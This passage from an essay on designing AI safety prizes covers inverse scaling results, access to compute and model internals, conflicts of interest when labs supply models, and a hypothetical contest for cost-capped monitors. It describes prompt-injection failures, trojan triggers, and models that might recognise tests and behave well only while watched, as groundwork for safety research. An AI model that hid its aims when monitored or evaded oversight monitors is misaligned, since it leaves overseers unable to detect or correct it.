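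Entrants needed little money. OpenAI gave them credits, and the data company Surge AI offered free help labelling their questions. The organisers' test program ran on Google's machines, so a laptop with a web browser was enough.

The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, for a total of $55,000, or 22% of the pool. They did not award the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five $20,000 second prizes, because no entry showed convincingly that the failure it found would have serious real-world consequences.

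Researchers at Google then tried the eleven winning tasks on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained with about 4.5 times as much compute as any model in the contest. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that performance kept falling as models grew on only four of the tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it rose throughout. The table gives four examples, with GPT-4 results where OpenAI provided them.

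| Task | What the model had to do | Models in the contest | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | Judge a valid logical argument | Fell from near 100% to near 0% | GPT-4 scored near 100% |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Began near chance, then mostly fell below it | GPT-4 scored 100% |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Fell fairly steadily | GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model |
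| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying it | Improved, then got worse | PaLM still got worse with size |

A larger model's score can recover without the model having solved the task. On Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model did slightly better than the next largest but still worse than the smallest. On Modus Tollens, the correct answer to every question was "yes", so a model could go from 0% to 100% by changing which answer it preferred, without getting any better at logic.

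Wei and colleagues suggest that many of these tasks contain an easier task that a model may do instead of the intended one. When asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, a small model answers at random, a medium one answers "dog", as if the "not" were missing, and a large enough one answers correctly. An entrant who had only medium models would report a problem that larger models might not have.

Some problems also may not show up in small models. On Prompt Injection, models improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, then started to obey the sentences they were supposed to copy. On Hindsight Neglect, scores fell below chance only at around 10²² operations. At GPT-3's ratio of compute to size, 10²² operations corresponds to about 5.6 billion parameters, so researchers limited to models under a billion would probably have missed both problems.

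Modern caps allow much bigger models than that, such as the gpt-oss-120b in Nitarach's AIMO entry, but the labs' closed models have improved too.

Work since 2025 shows that size still doesn't help on every problem. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 (7.7%) of 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. The small models averaged 66.1% on these 115 problems and the large ones 41.5%. Some of that gap is due to selection, because the researchers chose the problems on which small models did better. Still, 7.7% is too large a share for a sponsor to assume that a weakness in a small model will shrink with size, or that a large model will have no new weaknesses.

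Some findings carry over to other models, such as the one from OpenAI's gpt-oss contest that also applied to o4-mini. But we can't infer from this one case how many of the other findings would not carry over.

The most worrying behaviour may be the least likely to show up in small models. McKenzie and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model could behave well in training but pursue a different aim elsewhere. They thought nobody had yet observed this partly because 2023 models were bad at telling when someone was monitoring them. A contest restricted to models without that ability couldn't find the problem.

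It makes more sense to let entrants search on cheap models and have the organiser repeat the promising results on large ones, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did. Repeating a test of a thousand 200-token questions would cost only $2 at $10 per million tokens. For findings of this kind, getting access to the right model is often harder than paying for the computing.

### Computing, permission and internals

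Outsiders may lack three separate things: computing, permission to query a frontier model, and access to its internals.

Contestants with enough money for computing may still lack permission to use a model. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. During such a restriction, an outsider couldn't test the model, whatever their budget. Red-teamers may also need an exemption from a lab's usual terms, since they deliberately send requests that could get an ordinary customer banned.

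A model's internals are its parameters and the numbers it computes while working on an answer. A customer who queries a closed model sees only the text that comes back. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) argues that this text may not reveal whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in some unusual situation, because the system may recognise a test and behave well during it. Researchers who can examine the internals might find the tendency without tricking the model into showing it.

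Credits therefore supply computing and, if the lab agrees, permission to query a model, but not access to its internals. An open-weight model gives outsiders that access, but their findings may not apply to the labs' closed models.

A compromise between full access and none may eventually be possible. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on how outsiders can gather trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to their parameters. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists several approaches, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. For now, a contest that requires access to a frontier model's internals needs a lab's cooperation.

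### What organisers have supplied

Safety funders have mostly given out computing through grants. A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, while a prize pays afterwards.

| Programme | Type | Money | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2023 | Prize | $30,000 | A version of the contest with a smaller model |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | Prize | $250,000 | The organiser has a free computing cluster for safety researchers |
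| Alignment Project | Grant | Usually £50,000 to £1 million per project | Computing from Amazon's cloud service |
| White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 | Prize | Over $150,000 | The organiser runs the entries |

In the Trojan Detection Challenges, organisers hide secret triggers, called trojans, that make AI models misbehave, and entrants try to find them. An earlier edition, described in *Trojan Detection Challenge*, offered $100 compute grants to student teams that couldn't otherwise take part. At $2 an hour, $100 would rent a GPU for about two days, which might be enough to try a method but not to develop one.

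The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge used language models and had separate contests for a base model and a larger one "to enable broader participation", according to NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023). In the trojan-finding track, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) counts 188 people in the base-model contest and 121 in the large-model one. The smaller model may well have attracted people who couldn't afford to work on the larger one, although some may have wanted an easier start. CodaLab lists a $30,000 reward beside every contest, probably because the contests shared one prize pool.

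Separate contests also help the sponsor deal with the transfer problem. The sponsor could accept entries built on the small model, run the best ones itself on the large model, and pay the full prize only to those that work on both.

SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety, rewarded new tests of how safe models are. The center's *Field Building* lists three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The contest drew nearly a hundred submissions and paid out the full $250,000, according to the center's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Entrants had 11 months, from March 2024 to February 2025, compared with four for the Inverse Scaling Prize. The center runs its computing cluster as an ongoing service for safety researchers, separate from the prize.

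The Alignment Project is an international group of funders led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* offers researchers up to £1 million and cloud computing for "technical experiments beyond typical academic reach". The Canadian part gave four projects $165,000 each for one year, with specialised computing and a possible second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). A single large grant from the programme can be several times the whole SafeBench pool.

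Labs have been less generous with individual researchers. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic had a similar programme for safety research. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic donate credits for AI forecasting*, the two labs also donated credits for a $30,000 forecasting tournament (not a safety prize) to entrants who described their program and estimated how many tokens it would need. Allocating credits by need probably wastes less than giving every team the same amount, but someone has to judge the requests.

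In OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Challenge, the ten best ideas for preventing catastrophic misuse of AI would earn up to $25,000 in API credits, according to MSPoweruser's *With OpenAI Preparedness Challenge, you can win API credits worth $25,000*. Credits awarded after the contest can't help an entrant with little money compete in it, and they can only be spent with the company that gave them.

Most safety prizes in 2026 were small, though Gray Swan's red-teaming contest offered $300,000. AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* offered $10,000 for tools suited to African communities. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) gave $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September to research on AI systems that accept human correction. These awards rewarded finished work, so they needed no rules on computing, but they did nothing for people who couldn't afford to start.

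Delaney's essay *AI safety prizes* recommends combining grants and prizes, because some of the best people may be too poor or too cautious to work for months on the chance of winning. AIxCC did this on a large scale, paying each finalist $2 million before the final.

### When the supplier owns the model

A lab that supplies access to its own model has a stake in the result. It may choose a version with unusually strong safeguards, watch entrants' queries, fix the weaknesses they find before the official scoring, or withdraw access. It could do any of this in good faith, because a company that sees an attack on its product has good reason to stop it, even if doing so spoils the contest.

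The Inverse Scaling Prize shows how much a supplier can control which results outsiders see. OpenAI's GPT-4 report featured the Hindsight Neglect task, on which the model scored 100%. The organisers received GPT-4 results for five other tasks in private correspondence, with no further details about the model, and had no scores for the remaining five. OpenAI did share the poor result on Memo Trap, so it wasn't hiding every failure, but outsiders had no way to obtain the missing information.

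Google's retest had a similar weakness, since Wei and colleagues were testing their own employer's model, PaLM. Their first version also used altered prompts, though later versions used the contest's exact prompts. Other researchers could check the public questions but not PaLM's answers.

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for external safety checks while developing private oversight systems, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026). That month, more than 100 experts signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for outside evaluators who work inside the labs, IBTimes' *More Than 100 AI Experts Sign a Letter* (2026) reports. A prize sponsor's contract with a lab should also set conditions. It should fix the model version and the scoring date, guarantee access until scoring ends, and give the lab no vote on who wins. If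 the model is already on sale, the sponsor can avoid most of the risks these terms address by paying for access as an ordinary customer.

AIxCC dealt with the conflict by barring its suppliers from competing. Barring labs from a safety prize would have a serious drawback, because a lab can put a winning method into use. An outsider with an excellent monitor still has to persuade a lab to adopt it, and it may not fit the lab's systems. Labs' researchers can also develop methods that use the internals of frontier models, which outsiders can't do.

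Delaney suggests that some prizes could exclude work from frontier labs, since cash motivates independent researchers more. A sponsor could instead let labs enter for the ranking but reserve the cash for outsiders. Each entry should be tested on a model that the entrant doesn't own, so that a lab can't win through private knowledge of it. The sponsor could also pay an outsider a bonus when a developer adopts the winning method, though this would give the developer some say over who gets paid.

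Another proposal would pay for labs to examine each other. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes an offer of $5 million to $20 million from SFC, a philanthropic organisation. With the inspected lab's consent, an independent body would start and supervise each inspection and hire a rival lab to provide experts and computing. This would bring in people who know how frontier models work without letting a lab assess itself, although rivals have reasons to find fault or to go easy on each other.

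### Capping what a safeguard costs to run

In a safety prize, a compute cap is more useful for limiting what a safeguard costs to run than for making entrants equal. Developers pay for a safeguard on every query, so they may never deploy one that doubles the bill, however well it works. Cost was a problem for the prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

Delaney proposes a contest of this kind for AI control, the field that tries to keep a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor for a strong model deliberately trained to misbehave. The supervisor would have to catch harmful actions with a minimum reliability while staying within a compute limit.

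The White-Box Estimation Challenge, from the Alignment Research Center (unrelated to the ARC Prize), already limits how much computing a safety method can use, though on a much simpler problem. Each entry is an algorithm that receives the parameters of a small neural network and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. The obvious approach is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs. Hilton and colleagues hope entrants will find better algorithms that work out the answer from the parameters, but they allow any method.

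The cap counts arithmetic operations instead of machine hours. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the network in the last phase, which closed in October 2026, had 16 layers of 1,024 units, and an algorithm could use 2⁴¹ operations (about 2.2 trillion). One run of that network takes about 2²⁵ operations, if each multiplication and each addition counts as one, so the cap allows about 2¹⁶ runs, or 65,536. The earlier phases used smaller networks and smaller budgets in almost exactly the same ratio. To be useful, an algorithm has to beat the average of about 65,000 samples within the same operation budget, and the score shows directly whether it does.

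Counting operations also keeps entrants from winning through faster code or better chips, but someone has to build the counter. Hilton and colleagues warned that their counter could be cheated, for instance by an entrant changing its stored totals. At first the organisers counted computing done outside the counting software against entrants, and in the last phase they banned it. They also mistakenly ran a preliminary check with a limit of 10 billion operations instead of the real 68 billion, so it rejected some valid entries. AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions* (2026) lists nine that the organisers regraded after an entrant noticed the error.

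The networks in this contest are untrained, with random parameters, and the largest has about 17 million of them. The Alignment Research Center is betting that researchers can adapt the winning methods to trained networks step by step, but nobody has shown that this will work for a frontier model.

### An invented contest for monitors

Suppose a sponsor holds a contest for better monitors, which are programs that read a model's queries and answers and flag dangerous ones. The contest and its prices are invented. Each entry may add at most 5% to the cost of a query. The organiser gives entrants credits for development and runs every entry on a hidden model that entrants can't use.

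If the hidden model costs 2 cents per typical query, a 5% cap lets a monitor spend 0.1 cents. Suppose each query and its answer total 5,000 tokens. A small monitor that costs 10 cents per million tokens would add 0.05 cents, or 2.5%, and a large one that costs $1 per million would add 0.5 cents, or 25%. If the small monitor catches 80% of attacks and the large one 90%, with equally few false alarms, the large one would win an uncapped contest. Under the cap, the small one would win because the large one is over the limit.

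An entrant might combine the two monitors, so that the small one reads everything and passes the most suspicious tenth to the large one. The average extra cost would be exactly 5%, but a query that reached the large monitor would cost 27.5% extra, so the strict rule would disqualify the combination. A cap on the average is probably better for most sponsors, since developers care mainly about the total bill. However, attackers could drive up the cost by flooding the service with suspicious-looking queries.

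The cap must also cover the work a monitor creates for people. Answering 100,000 harmless queries costs $2,000, and the cap leaves $100 for monitoring them. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of the queries and each alert takes a dollar's worth of staff time, the review costs $500. The organiser could charge this review to the monitor's budget or require a much lower rate of false alarms. Otherwise, entrants could keep their programs cheap by leaving the hard decisions to the developer's staff.

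The contest wouldn't cap training compute, so a rich team could train a large monitor and then distil it into a small one, as NVIDIA's team did for AIMO. That is an unfair advantage, but the sponsor would get a better monitor, and developers would pay for the training only once. Spread over 100 million queries a day for a year, a $1 million training run would add about 0.14% to the cost of each query. To reduce the unfairness, the organiser could give $20,000 in credits to any team with a sound short proposal, enough for a million queries to a model priced like the hidden one.

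Teams can't develop their monitors on the hidden model, so they have to use other models. The final score then measures whether a monitor works on a model it wasn't built for, which a developer needs to know before using it on next year's model. The organiser could use two hidden models of very different sizes and rank each monitor by its lower score.

The organiser can collect the queries and the hidden model's answers beforehand and test the monitors on these recordings, without running the model during the contest. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, worked this way. Entrants wrote programs to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly, and the organisers ran these programs on unreleased recorded answers. Recordings cost little, and the lab can't change the model after seeing the entries. However, they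 can't show how an attacker would adapt to a particular monitor, so the organiser should also pay red-teamers to attack the finalists.

The organiser still has to decide whether monitors may use the model's internals. A probe is a small program that looks for warning signs in the numbers a model computes. It can need almost no extra computing because the model has already produced those numbers, so under a 5% cap, probes might beat every monitor that reads text. Labs can build probes for their own models, but outsiders can't do so for a closed model unless the organiser supplies recorded internals to train them on.

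| Rule | Effect on who can enter | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on running cost | Favours teams that can develop and test expensive monitors | Detection at any price |
| At most 5% extra per query | Helps teams with small, efficient monitors | Detection at a price developers might accept |
| Development credits | Brings in teams without money | The same as before |
| Hidden model | Admits teams without permission to query it | Whether the monitor works on an unfamiliar model |
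| Text only | Puts labs and outsiders on similar terms | Detection without access to internals |
| Internals allowed | Favours labs, unless the organiser supplies recordings | Closer to what the model's owner could achieve |

The sponsor could run the text-only contest on a closed model and a second contest on an open-weight model, where entrants could use the model's internals. Outsiders could enter both. A lab that liked the winning probe could then train a version on its own model's internals without having to share them.
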